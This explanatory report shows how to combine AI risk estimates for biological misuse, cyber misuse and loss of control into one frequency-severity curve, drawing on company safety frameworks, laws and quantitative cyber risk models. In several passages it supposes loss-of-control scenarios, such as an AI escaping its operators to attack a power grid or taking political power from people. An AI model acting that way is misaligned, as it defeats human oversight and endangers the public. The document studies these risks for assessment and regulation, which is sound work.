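# Combining biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI into one frequency-severity curve

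## Frequency-severity curves and the three AI pathways

A frequency-severity curve shows how often events of at least a given severity occur. Safety analysts use it for rare disasters, such as explosions at chemical plants and accidents at nuclear reactors. When they measure severity in deaths, they call it an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the expected number of events per year that kill at least N people.

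Advanced AI could cause mass death in several ways, including through its use to make biological weapons, its use in cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Companies and governments take these three risks seriously, but analysts usually study each one separately. A combined curve would show how often to expect an AI disaster of a given size from any of the three. Adding the separate curves together isn't enough to produce it, because the scenarios overlap, share causes, and differ greatly in how bad their worst cases are.

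### Reading an F-N curve

Suppose an analyst finds three possible accidents at a chemical plant. A small leak would happen about once in 100 years and kill 5 people. A large leak would happen about once in 1,000 years and kill 50. A burst storage tank would happen about once in 10,000 years and kill 500. The height of the curve at any N is the sum of the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least N people.

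| Deaths, N | Accidents that kill at least N people | F, events per year | About one event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Small leak, large leak, burst tank | 0.0111 | 90 years |
| 50 | Large leak, burst tank | 0.0011 | 900 years |
| 500 | Burst tank | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The curve can only fall or stay level as N grows, because any event that kills at least 500 people also kills at least 50. Analysts usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, where each step is a tenfold increase, because deaths and frequencies range widely. The right-hand end of the curve, where events are rarest and worst, is called the tail.

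The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths per year. For this plant it is 0.15, and each of the three accidents contributes a third. Another plant, where one worker dies about every seven years and nothing worse can happen, has the same average. Most people would not regard the two plants as equally dangerous, but the average does not show the difference.

Regulators faced this problem long before AI. A standard account is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a public guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed the country's nuclear sites. Any estimate of risk involves a probability, an event and a severity, and HSE held that analysts must make all three explicit when the risk falls on society as a whole. Lightning gives each person in Britain about a 1 in 10 million chance of death per year, but it generally kills one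 person at a time, and people mostly ignore it. In 1963, water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people. People who live below a dam bear its risk while others farther away share the benefit, and those at risk may have had little say in the arrangement. An F-N curve suits decisions of this kind because it shows the frequency of accidents separately from the number of people they kill.

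The same concern extends to chemical plants and other major non-nuclear hazards on land. HSE's *Societal Risk* is a briefing for an advisory group on how to estimate the risk to society around these sites, both for regulating them and for deciding what to build nearby. Some regulators also draw a limit line on the graph, above which they judge a risk unacceptable.

### Frequency, probability and what counts as one event

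F is a frequency, which is not the same as a probability. A frequency of 2 events per year makes sense, while a probability of 2 does not. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of at least one event in T years is

P = 1 − e^(−FT).

When the expected number of events is small, it is nearly equal to the probability of at least one event. At the chemical plant, the frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people is 0.0011 per year, so over 50 years an analyst expects 0.055 such accidents, and the probability of at least one is 5.4%. The difference grows as the expected number rises. An event with a frequency of 0.1 per year has an expected count of one over ten years, but a 63% chance of happening at least once in that time.

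For AI, neither condition behind the formula can be assumed to hold. Models and safeguards change quickly, so F differs from year to year, and the analyst has to replace FT with the sum of the yearly frequencies. Some of the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so "1 in 1,000 per year" can only mean the chance in a given year if the event has not already happened. Forecasters tend to give the probability that an event will happen by some date. A 10% chance over 20 years corresponds to a frequency of about 0.0053 per year if the rate is constant, but the frequency in a particular year may differ if the rate changes.

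An F-N curve also counts single events, not a year's total harm. Ten attacks in one year that kill 20 people each add up to 200 deaths, yet they contribute nothing to the curve at N = 50. The gap can be large for cybercrime. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with $16.6 billion in reported losses. That is about $19,000 per complaint. They also use an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, but warn against comparing it with a legal threshold of $1 billion, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

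Analysts therefore have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. A pandemic that starts from one release is most naturally a single event, even if the deaths spread over three years. It is harder to decide how to count a criminal group's use of the same AI tool against a hundred hospitals over six months. The campaign might fall far out in the tail if it is counted as one event, but hardly show above N = 10 if each attack is counted separately. Analysts who study different pathways can easily choose different counting rules, and their curves then measure different things.

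### The three pathways

A pathway is a set of scenarios in which an AI system contributes to or causes mass harm. In biological misuse, a person who intends harm uses AI to help make and release a pathogen. A contagious pathogen could kill people in many countries before vaccines or quarantine stopped it. In cyber misuse, an attacker uses AI to break into or disable computer systems, and could kill many people by cutting off power, water or hospital care for long enough. In loss of control, an AI system causes harm by acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. It might kill people with a pathogen or a cyberattack, or by taking over weapons or infrastructure.

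In these definitions, "biological" and "cyber" describe the means of harm, while "loss of control" describes whose intentions lie behind it, so a scenario can fit more than one pathway. Such scenarios form the overlap. For example, an AI system that escapes its operators and attacks a power grid is a cyber disaster by its means and a loss of control by its origin. Reserving the word "misuse" for harm that a person intends separates many of these cases, but it does not settle how to classify a case where a criminal uses an AI system to attack one target and then cannot stop it from attacking others.

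### How companies and governments judge the pathways

Many companies that build advanced models publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve such policies. The most common threats in them were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Naver and xAI listed loss of control, while G42 listed only biological and cyber threats and Meta only cyber, chemical and biological ones. The nine common elements METR used to sort the policies, from thresholds to accountability, did not include an estimate of the combined risk from all threats.

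Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since revised or added to their frameworks. Google's goes furthest in treating threats one at a time. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets capability levels for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets others for AI research and for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intend. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as acceptable. A model that reaches one becomes acceptable once Google judges that safeguards have dealt with the risk at that level. Alert thresholds flag a model that comes close to a level, but they also treat each level separately. A model just short of every level can therefore get the same verdict as one far below all of them, although its combined risk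 might be much higher.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets legal requirements and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the older framework remains its foundation. For CBRN, cyber and loss of control, the company now reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm, which are the two quantities an F-N curve needs. But it expresses these estimates mainly as tiers, which describe what a model can do. Tier 2 in biology means that a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Tier 2 in cyber means, roughly, that it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Neither description includes a number of deaths or a rate, so the tiers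 cannot be added together across categories. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers in each category, with safety margins, and it describes no further step for the categories together. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from those for self-improvement.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses each threat and then overall risk. The commitment to assess overall risk is a single sentence and gives no method. The policy's table of thresholds has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyber. Anterola and colleagues recount that an earlier version put off setting a cyber threshold and that version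 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic may still include cyber threats in a Risk Report, but the policy's minimum list does not require it to, so an "overall" assessment could leave out the cyber pathway and still comply.

Google treats AI that can do AI research as a risk factor for several pathways at once, and Anthropic warns that automated research could make all its other listed threats develop very quickly. An analyst would call such a capability a shared cause, because it makes several pathways more likely together. Both companies give it its own threshold, alongside the threats it would make worse.

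The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a combined assessment. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories define risk tiers for each. Under Measure 4.1, they must then explain and justify how they decide whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The Code leaves the method for this overall judgement to the companies and allows them to state estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which cannot be added together. It also notes that one risk can trigger others, but gives no procedure for including this in the overall judgement.

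OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company presents as the public summary of what it does under the Code, contains no overall judgement. The fuller version that signatories give to the EU's AI Office may contain one. The requirement seems to have had little effect so far on how companies publicly describe their decisions.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses one definition of catastrophic risk, based on the size of the harm, for several kinds of AI danger. The threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, according to the archived copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Anterola and colleagues report the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. A combined curve needs a common measure of severity, which the company tiers lack.

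The definition is still narrower than the three pathways. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Much cyber misuse would involve a person directing the attack throughout and using AI as a tool, which seems to fall outside the cyber clause. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't specify a frequency. On an F-N graph, its threshold gives only an approximate position on the horizontal axis, near N = 50, because serious injuries count as well as deaths. OpenAI's version of the threshold is more than 50 fatalities, with no mention of injuries.

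| | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control | Judgement across pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two thresholds, with chemical weapons | No threshold | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Overall assessment, no stated method |
| OpenAI | Three tiers, within CBRN | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Review of each category |
| Google | Capability levels, within CBRN | Capability level | Levels for AI research and misalignment | One level at a time |
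| European Commission | On the list, within CBRN | On the list | On the list | Each risk and the overall risk, no stated method |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading control | Common severity threshold, no total |

Even the word "catastrophic" refers to different parts of the curve. Anthropic reserves it for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and its threshold for novel weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, more than 100,000 times the casualty threshold in SB 53. Two assessors could therefore both report a low catastrophic risk while referring to harms of vastly different severity.

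A company or regulator that wanted to estimate overall risk would first need to give the three curves the same unit of harm and the same definition of an event, then work out how to add them. It would also need to account for dependence between the pathways, since one stolen model or failed safeguard, for instance, could affect them all. Some scenarios mix misuse with loss of control, so the sum may count them twice or miss them. It would also need to examine what the total would not show, especially whether the pathway behind most of the expected events is also behind the worst ones.

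## Adding three illustrative curves step by step

Suppose an analyst has drawn an F-N curve for each pathway. All three curves measure harm in deaths and use the same rule for what counts as a single event. The frequencies below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Deaths, N | Biological misuse, events per year | Cyber misuse, events per year | Loss of control, events per year | Combined, events per year |
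|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| At least 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| At least 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.000301 |

The analyst gets the last column by adding across each row. In this example, an AI disaster that kills at least 100 people happens about once in 83 years, one that kills at least 10,000 about once in 830 years, and one that kills at least a million about once in 3,300 years. To do the same on a graph, the analyst chooses a number of deaths, reads the frequency from each curve at that point, and adds the three frequencies. If the frequency scale is logarithmic, adding the heights of the curves instead would multiply the frequencies.

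### Why frequencies add

If conditions stayed the same for 100,000 years, these frequencies would produce about 1,000 cyberattacks, 100 biological attacks and 100 losses of control that each killed at least 100 people. A single list of all these events would have about 1,200 entries, or 0.012 per year. Merging the lists does not change the total number of entries, so the frequencies add. This is true even if the pathways are not independent. If every biological attack came a week after a cyberattack, and the analyst counted the two as separate events, the merged list would still have about 1,200 entries.

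Nuclear analysts use the same rule. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), a technical guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, models accidents as a Poisson process, in which the chance of an accident tomorrow does not depend on when the last one happened. If several independent processes of this kind can each damage a reactor core, core damage from any cause is also a Poisson process, and its frequency is the sum of their frequencies. According to the guide, analysts can still add the mean estimates when several of the estimates share a source of uncertainty.

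Independence matters more when the analyst turns a frequency into a probability. At 0.012 events per year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The chance is about 1.2% for an event that kills at least 10,000 people and 0.3% for one that kills at least a million. But if disasters always came in pairs, there would be 0.006 pairs per year, and the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be only 5.8%. The combined curve would look the same, since it shows only the average rate.

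Adding the pathways' probabilities instead of their frequencies overstates the combined risk. Over ten years, the chance of an event that kills at least 100 people is 9.5% for cyber misuse and 1.0% for each of the other two pathways. These add up to 11.5%, slightly more than the correct 11.3%, because the sum counts a decade with two kinds of disaster twice. The error is small here, but three independent pathways with a 50% chance each would add up to 150%, when the correct figure is 87.5%. An analyst who starts with probabilities can avoid the problem by converting them to frequencies, adding those, and converting the total back to a probability.

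The sum is exact only if each event is counted in exactly one curve. Suppose the cyber and loss-of-control teams both counted cases where an AI system escapes its operators and attacks a power grid, and that such attacks killing at least 10,000 people occur 0.0002 times per year. The analyst would then have to subtract 0.0002 from the summed frequency of 0.0012 at 10,000 deaths, which gives 0.001 per year.

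The total will be too low if an event is missing from every curve. This can happen with a joint event. If a cyberattack kills 6,000 people and a biological attack in the same operation kills another 6,000, neither team will record an event with at least 10,000 deaths, even though the operation killed 12,000. Other events are missing because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on modelling catastrophic losses from AI, says that it is impossible to anticipate every pathway to extreme risk. If so, even a perfectly calculated total covers only the scenarios that somebody has modelled.

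### Which pathway drives the tail

A pathway's tail share at a given severity is its frequency divided by the combined frequency. For loss of control at a million deaths, this is 0.0002 / 0.000301, or about 66%.

| Deaths, N | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| At least 10,000 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| At least 1,000,000 | 33% | 0.3% | 66% |

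In this example, cyber misuse causes five out of six events that kill at least 100 people, but only about one in 300 of those that kill at least a million, because its curve falls so steeply. *Dark Speculation* describes catastrophic loss with two variables, how often events occur and how large the loss from each is, and the same split helps here. Of the cyberattacks that kill at least 100 people, only 1 in 10,000 kills at least a million. The proportion is 1 in 10 for biological attacks and 1 in 5 for losses of control, which are rare.

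The combined curve does not show how much each risk contributes. If the analyst swapped the cyber and loss-of-control frequencies at a million deaths, the total would still be 0.000301, but cyber misuse would account for two-thirds of it. A regulator who saw only the total could not tell the two situations apart and might spend money on the wrong risk. Halving the frequency of cyber disasters at every severity would cut the combined frequency by 42% at 100 deaths but by only 0.2% at a million. Halving the frequency of losses of control would cut it by 4% at 100 deaths and by 33% at a million.

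The simplest remedy is to draw the three pathway curves on the same graph as the total. The combined curve then runs just above the cyber curve on the left and bends towards the loss-of-control curve on the right. Stacking the pathways as coloured layers under the total works badly on a logarithmic scale because the height of each layer misrepresents its share of events. Suppose the vertical axis starts at one in ten million per year, with biological misuse at the bottom of the stack, loss of control above it and cyber misuse on top. At 100 deaths, the biological layer, with 8% of events, would take up four of the roughly five tenfold steps, while the cyber layer, with 83%, would take up less than one.

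A linear scale shows the layers in their correct proportions but makes the tail almost invisible. If the stack is 12 centimetres high at 100 deaths, it is 3 millimetres high at a million. Analysts can solve this by adding a second graph directly under the F-N curve, with every stack stretched to 100% so that the layers show tail shares. The upper graph then shows the frequency of disasters of each size, and the lower one shows their sources. If an analyst has estimates at only a few severities, a table of shares can replace the lower graph.

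Tail shares also help to compare safeguards. IAEA's formula for how much of a reactor's total risk involves a particular component multiplies the component's contribution to each hazard by that hazard's share of the total, then adds the results. The same formula works for AI. Suppose stolen models play a part in 40% of cyber disasters and 10% of disasters in each other pathway, whatever the number of deaths. They would then be involved in 35% of events that kill at least 100 people, but only 10% of those that kill at least a million. An analyst who looked only at the more common disasters would overestimate how much preventing theft would help to avoid the worst ones.

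### Dividing a limit or testing the total

Suppose a regulator decides that AI disasters killing at least 10,000 people should happen no more than once in 1,000 years, a frequency of 0.001 per year. Biological misuse is at 0.0005, cyber misuse at 0.0003 and loss of control at 0.0004. Three teams that each checked one pathway against the limit would all report an acceptable risk, but the total is 0.0012, which is 20% above the limit.

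The same thing happens whenever a limit applies to each part of a risk and the number of parts can grow. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* uses the example of a car that sometimes has a fatal technical failure. If 1,000 people buy the car, it kills 0.01 people per year on average. If 10 million people buy it, it kills 100 per year, and the public may no longer accept it, although the risk to each driver has not changed.

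Limits on separate AI risks leave the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, recommends in one assessment that the company state its risk tolerance for each domain as a probability and severity. These limits could be compared across domains, unlike today's tiers, but a company could meet every one and still exceed any sensible limit on total risk.

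One solution is to divide the limit among the pathways. With equal shares, each could have a frequency of up to 0.00033 at 10,000 deaths. If every pathway stays within its share, the total stays within the limit, at least for the events that appear on the curves. Each team can check its own work without waiting for the others. In the example, cyber misuse would pass, while biological misuse and loss of control would fail.

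Equal shares can be stricter than necessary. If biological misuse stayed at 0.0005 and the other two pathways fell to 0.0001 each, the total would be 0.0007, comfortably below the limit, but biological misuse would still exceed its share. The regulator could instead set shares in proportion to current frequencies, so that each pathway's frequency had to fall by a sixth. This would give the largest allowance to the pathway that was most dangerous to begin with, which seems hard to justify unless that pathway is also the hardest to make safer.

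The alternative is to test only the total. The three teams would then have to cut 0.0002 between them, wherever that was easiest. But nobody could say whether the system had passed until all three curves were ready and the analyst had dealt with the overlap. In the earlier example, two teams counted the same attacks on power grids. Correcting that mistake would lower the total from 0.0012 to exactly 0.001, and the system would pass instead of failing. Someone would also need the authority to tell one team to reduce its risk because of what another team had found.

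Aviation regulators divided a total limit on catastrophic failures among the individual ways an aircraft's systems could fail. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, gives the history. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total for every aircraft would have been a lot of work, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and limited each to one failure per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the one-in-a-billion limit.

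The method depends on the assumed count. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and that engineers check whether failures they treat as independent could have a common cause. The agency says it has kept the values because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. AI regulators have no comparable record to check their assumptions against. They would also have to divide the limit again whenever they recognised a new pathway.

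*Flood risk evaluation*, a textbook chapter by Dutch flood experts, describes a formula that derives a local limit from a national one using the number of independent places where the hazardous activity happens. It also explains how to extend a limit at one severity to a line covering a range of severities. A risk-neutral line allows disasters with ten times as many deaths to happen a tenth as often, while a risk-averse line might allow them only a hundredth as often, because the public is especially averse to very large disasters.

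Extending the limit along a risk-neutral line through 0.001 at 10,000 deaths would allow a frequency of 0.00001 at a million deaths. The combined curve is 30 times that limit, loss of control is 20 times and biological misuse is 10 times, while cyber misuse is well below it. The risk-averse line allows only 0.0000001, and even cyber misuse is 10 times that. A regulator who tested only at 10,000 deaths would see a total 20% over the limit and miss the much larger breach at a million deaths.

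Some risk analysts think limit lines are the wrong tool altogether. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of 1/N. One system has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and another has an accident every 100 years that kills 100. Each is exactly at the limit, so under a consistent test the two together should also be just tolerable.

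The combined system has an accident frequency of 0.11 at 10 deaths. That is only 55% of the 0.2 allowed if the regulator adds the two limits to get 2/N, but 10% too high if the regulator keeps the original limit of 1/N for the pair. Evans and Verlander would rather minimise expected harm, which does not have this problem because each system kills one person per year on average, so together they kill two.

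The inconsistency matters less for a regulator who sets a single limit for all of society, because that regulator never has to give each pathway its own full limit. But the objection that a limit line ignores most of the curve still applies. A system can exceed the limit by a lot at one severity or by a little at several, and a comparison with the line measures only the worst breach.

Expected harm has a different weakness, which is that it can depend almost entirely on the weakest estimates. Even if every event in the AI example killed only the minimum number of people for its row, the three pathways would kill an average of 311 people per year: 202 through loss of control, 104 through biological misuse and 5 through cyber misuse. Events that kill at least a million people account for 301 of those deaths, and their frequencies have the least evidence behind them. A regulator would do best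 to look at expected harm and the full curves together.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

The example so far assumes that all three teams measure harm in deaths, but in practice they may not. In their work on common safety thresholds, Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. For automated AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, they measure the speed of AI progress rather than harm. Nobody can add a frequency of billion-dollar attacks to a frequency of 100-death pandemics until they know how many deaths a billion dollars should count for.

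Governments already use an exchange rate between money and lives when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million per life for a base year of 2025. At that rate, $1 billion of damage is equivalent to about 70 deaths. The thresholds in California's SB 53, $1 billion or 50 casualties, imply a somewhat higher rate of about $20 million per casualty.

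The conversion makes it possible to draw one curve, but it distorts the result, most obviously by showing deaths that never happen. The illustrative model by Anterola and colleagues includes attacks on software suppliers that cost $500 million each, which converts to 35 deaths at the official rate. Under their assumptions, public access to an advanced model would add about 0.35 successful attacks of this kind per year. The converted curve would therefore show an AI disaster with at least 30 deaths about every three years, even if nobody died in any of them, which would badly mislead a reader who did not know about the conversion.

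Small crimes create the opposite problem. By the same model's estimate, public access would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm per year, equivalent to about 4,800 deaths. Almost three-quarters of that harm comes from attacks that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. An attack at the top of that range is equivalent to 0.04 of a death, so it does not appear on an F-N curve.

The official value is also narrower than its name suggests, because it measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This makes sense for valuing a road barrier, but its meaning for a pandemic is much less clear. A million deaths would count as $14.2 trillion, and the death of everyone alive as roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic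 output. The calculation treats human extinction as about eight billion separate deaths and ignores the loss of all future generations.

The rate for converting dollars to deaths is also partly a policy choice. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million per death for 2012, which made $1 billion equivalent to 110 deaths. It has since raised the figure to account for prices and incomes, so an attack with the same dollar cost now converts to fewer deaths and sits further left on the graph. Agencies also disagree about whose lives should count for more. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites objections to a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to double the value for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote that there was "no sound rationale" for the doubling.

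Anterola and colleagues call the exchange rate contestable and avoid it in their biological model by comparing casualties directly with the casualty threshold in SB 53. An analyst who wants a combined curve could similarly plot only deaths on the main graph and draw a separate curve for economic damage. Cyberattacks that kill people would count toward both curves. The disadvantage is that the regulator would have to judge two totals instead of one.

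Loss of control is harder to add because its worst outcomes may not involve deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". An AI system that permanently took political power away from people without killing anyone would meet this definition, but its severity on an F-N curve, which counts deaths, would be zero. No market price or survey provides a convincing way to convert lost self-government into an equivalent number of deaths.

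The analyst can at least show how much the answer matters. Suppose an AI takeover without deaths has a frequency of 0.0003 per year, which is also an invented number. If it counts as zero deaths, the curves don't change, and the tail share of loss of control at a million deaths stays at 66%. If it counts as the equivalent of a million deaths, the loss-of-control frequency rises by 0.0003 in every row of the table. The combined frequency at a million deaths doubles to about 0.0006, and the tail share of loss of control rises to 83%. At 10,000 deaths, the loss-of-control frequency would rise to 0.0007, which is still within the regulator's limit on its own, but the total would go from 20% to 50% above the limit.

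## AI risk models that add scenarios within a domain

The worked example used invented frequencies. To replace them, an analyst has to estimate how often an AI system's abilities would lead to harm and how severe the harm would be. Researchers have begun to do this for single domains, especially cyberattacks, which leave far more data than biological attacks or losses of control. Their models combine several scenarios, so they raise many of the same problems as a combined curve, on a smaller scale.

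### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-step method from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The method is meant for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice but has been tested in depth only on cyberattacks.

Analysts first choose scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations for cyber. They keep a few that are realistic, have been common in the past or would change most with AI.

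They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If 100 criminal groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded and each success cost $200,000, the expected damage would be $10 million per year.

In the third step, the analysts estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They rely on incident reports and past cases, and ask an expert to check the results. To test whether such checks catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three, and the reviewer objected to all three.

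The next two steps estimate what AI adds. For each factor, the analysts choose a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks for AI models. Experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with an AI model that can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They can revise their answers after a discussion. An analyst can later estimate the harm from a new AI model using only its benchmark scores.

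The final step combines all these estimates into one result for the scenario.

### Gates, networks and shared causes

Most attacks need several steps, and attackers can often carry out a step by more than one route. SaferAI combines the probabilities of these steps and routes using three kinds of rule, called gates. The examples below use two steps or routes with success rates of 50% and 40%.

| Gate | When it applies | Calculation | Chance of success |
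|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both steps | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| OR | Either route is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) | 70% |
| CHOICE | Either route is enough, but the attacker can try only one | Average of 0.5 and 0.4, if attackers choose each equally often | 45% |

These OR and AND calculations assume that attackers who succeed at one step are no more likely to succeed at the other. But a skilled attacker is likely to do well at both. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the others succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate at each step is then 50%. If the steps were independent, 25% of attackers would complete both. Instead, 34% do, because the skilled attackers tend to pass both steps. The chance of succeeding at one or more steps falls from 75% to 66% for the same reason.

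SaferAI handles this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. The attacker's skill becomes a node with arrows to both steps. When analysts can't identify the shared cause, they can link the probabilities with statistical functions called copulas, but Murray and colleagues left these out to keep the model simple.

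A network also prevents a kind of double counting. Suppose two attack routes start with the same break-in, which succeeds half the time, and each then needs a different second step with a 40% success rate. Each complete route has a 20% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 32%. Combining the two 20% totals with an OR gate gives 36% because it treats the shared break-in as two separate chances. SaferAI's method avoids this error by calculating the shared step only once.

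The same technique could link the three pathways. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals an advanced AI model in a given year. A biological disaster and a cyber disaster each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a year without a theft and a 2% chance in a year with one, so each has an overall chance of 0.29%. If the disasters were independent, both would happen in about one year in 119,000. With the stolen model as a common parent, both happen in about one year in 24,000. Adding the pathways would give the same total in both cases.

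Because these factors are uncertain, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a plausible value for each factor, calculates the expected damage, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some runs in which everything goes badly. Mixing experts' answers within a run would tend to cancel out their differences.

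The spread of results shows uncertainty about expected annual damage, but it can easily be mistaken for a frequency-severity curve. Suppose a $1 billion attack happens about once in 100 years, so its expected damage is $10 million per year. If the analyst thinks the true rate could be anywhere from once in 50 years to once in 200, the simulation will give results between $5 million and $20 million. None will be $1 billion, even though one attack would cause that much damage in a year.

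Murray and colleagues explain that their simulation varies only what experts are unsure about, not how events happen to turn out. If it shows a 5% chance of more than $20 million in annual damage, that means a 5% chance that the long-run average is above $20 million a year, not that 5% of years will be that bad. Drawing a frequency-severity curve would also require simulating individual attacks of different sizes. Murray and colleagues list a second layer of sampling, which could do this, as a possible extension.

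### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, including phishing, data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and disruption of infrastructure.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers had language models play the experts for the other scenarios. One human expert checked the language models' estimates for implausible values.

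In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. It was much higher again for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and its effect didn't come mainly through any one of the four factors. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

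The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and dollar amounts than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower figures for the other factors, so their estimate of total risk was lower. They were also more certain, and the gap between their estimates and the human ones grew as the tasks became harder. If this pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, the risk estimates for those scenarios are lower than human experts would have given, especially for the most capable AI systems.

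Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Their risk models rely on two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench for their own work because the best AI systems could already solve about 93% of it. With so little room left for higher scores, Cybench cannot distinguish dangerous AI systems from much more dangerous ones.

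The nine results are all in dollars of expected damage per year, so an analyst could add them, but the sum would not be the total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they gave up breadth and do not estimate total risk. The sum might also count some harm twice. In one of the nine scenarios, criminals break into networks and sell the access. If a buyer uses that access for ransomware, the loss could appear in both that scenario's model and a ransomware model.

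### What the models leave out

The last section showed that expected frequencies can be added even when the pathways depend on each other. But when factors depend on each other, multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, they make 100 attempts per year and 10% succeed, giving 10 successful attacks. If it helps a lot, they make 300 attempts and 30% succeed, giving 90. The average is 50 successful attacks per year, but multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives only 40.

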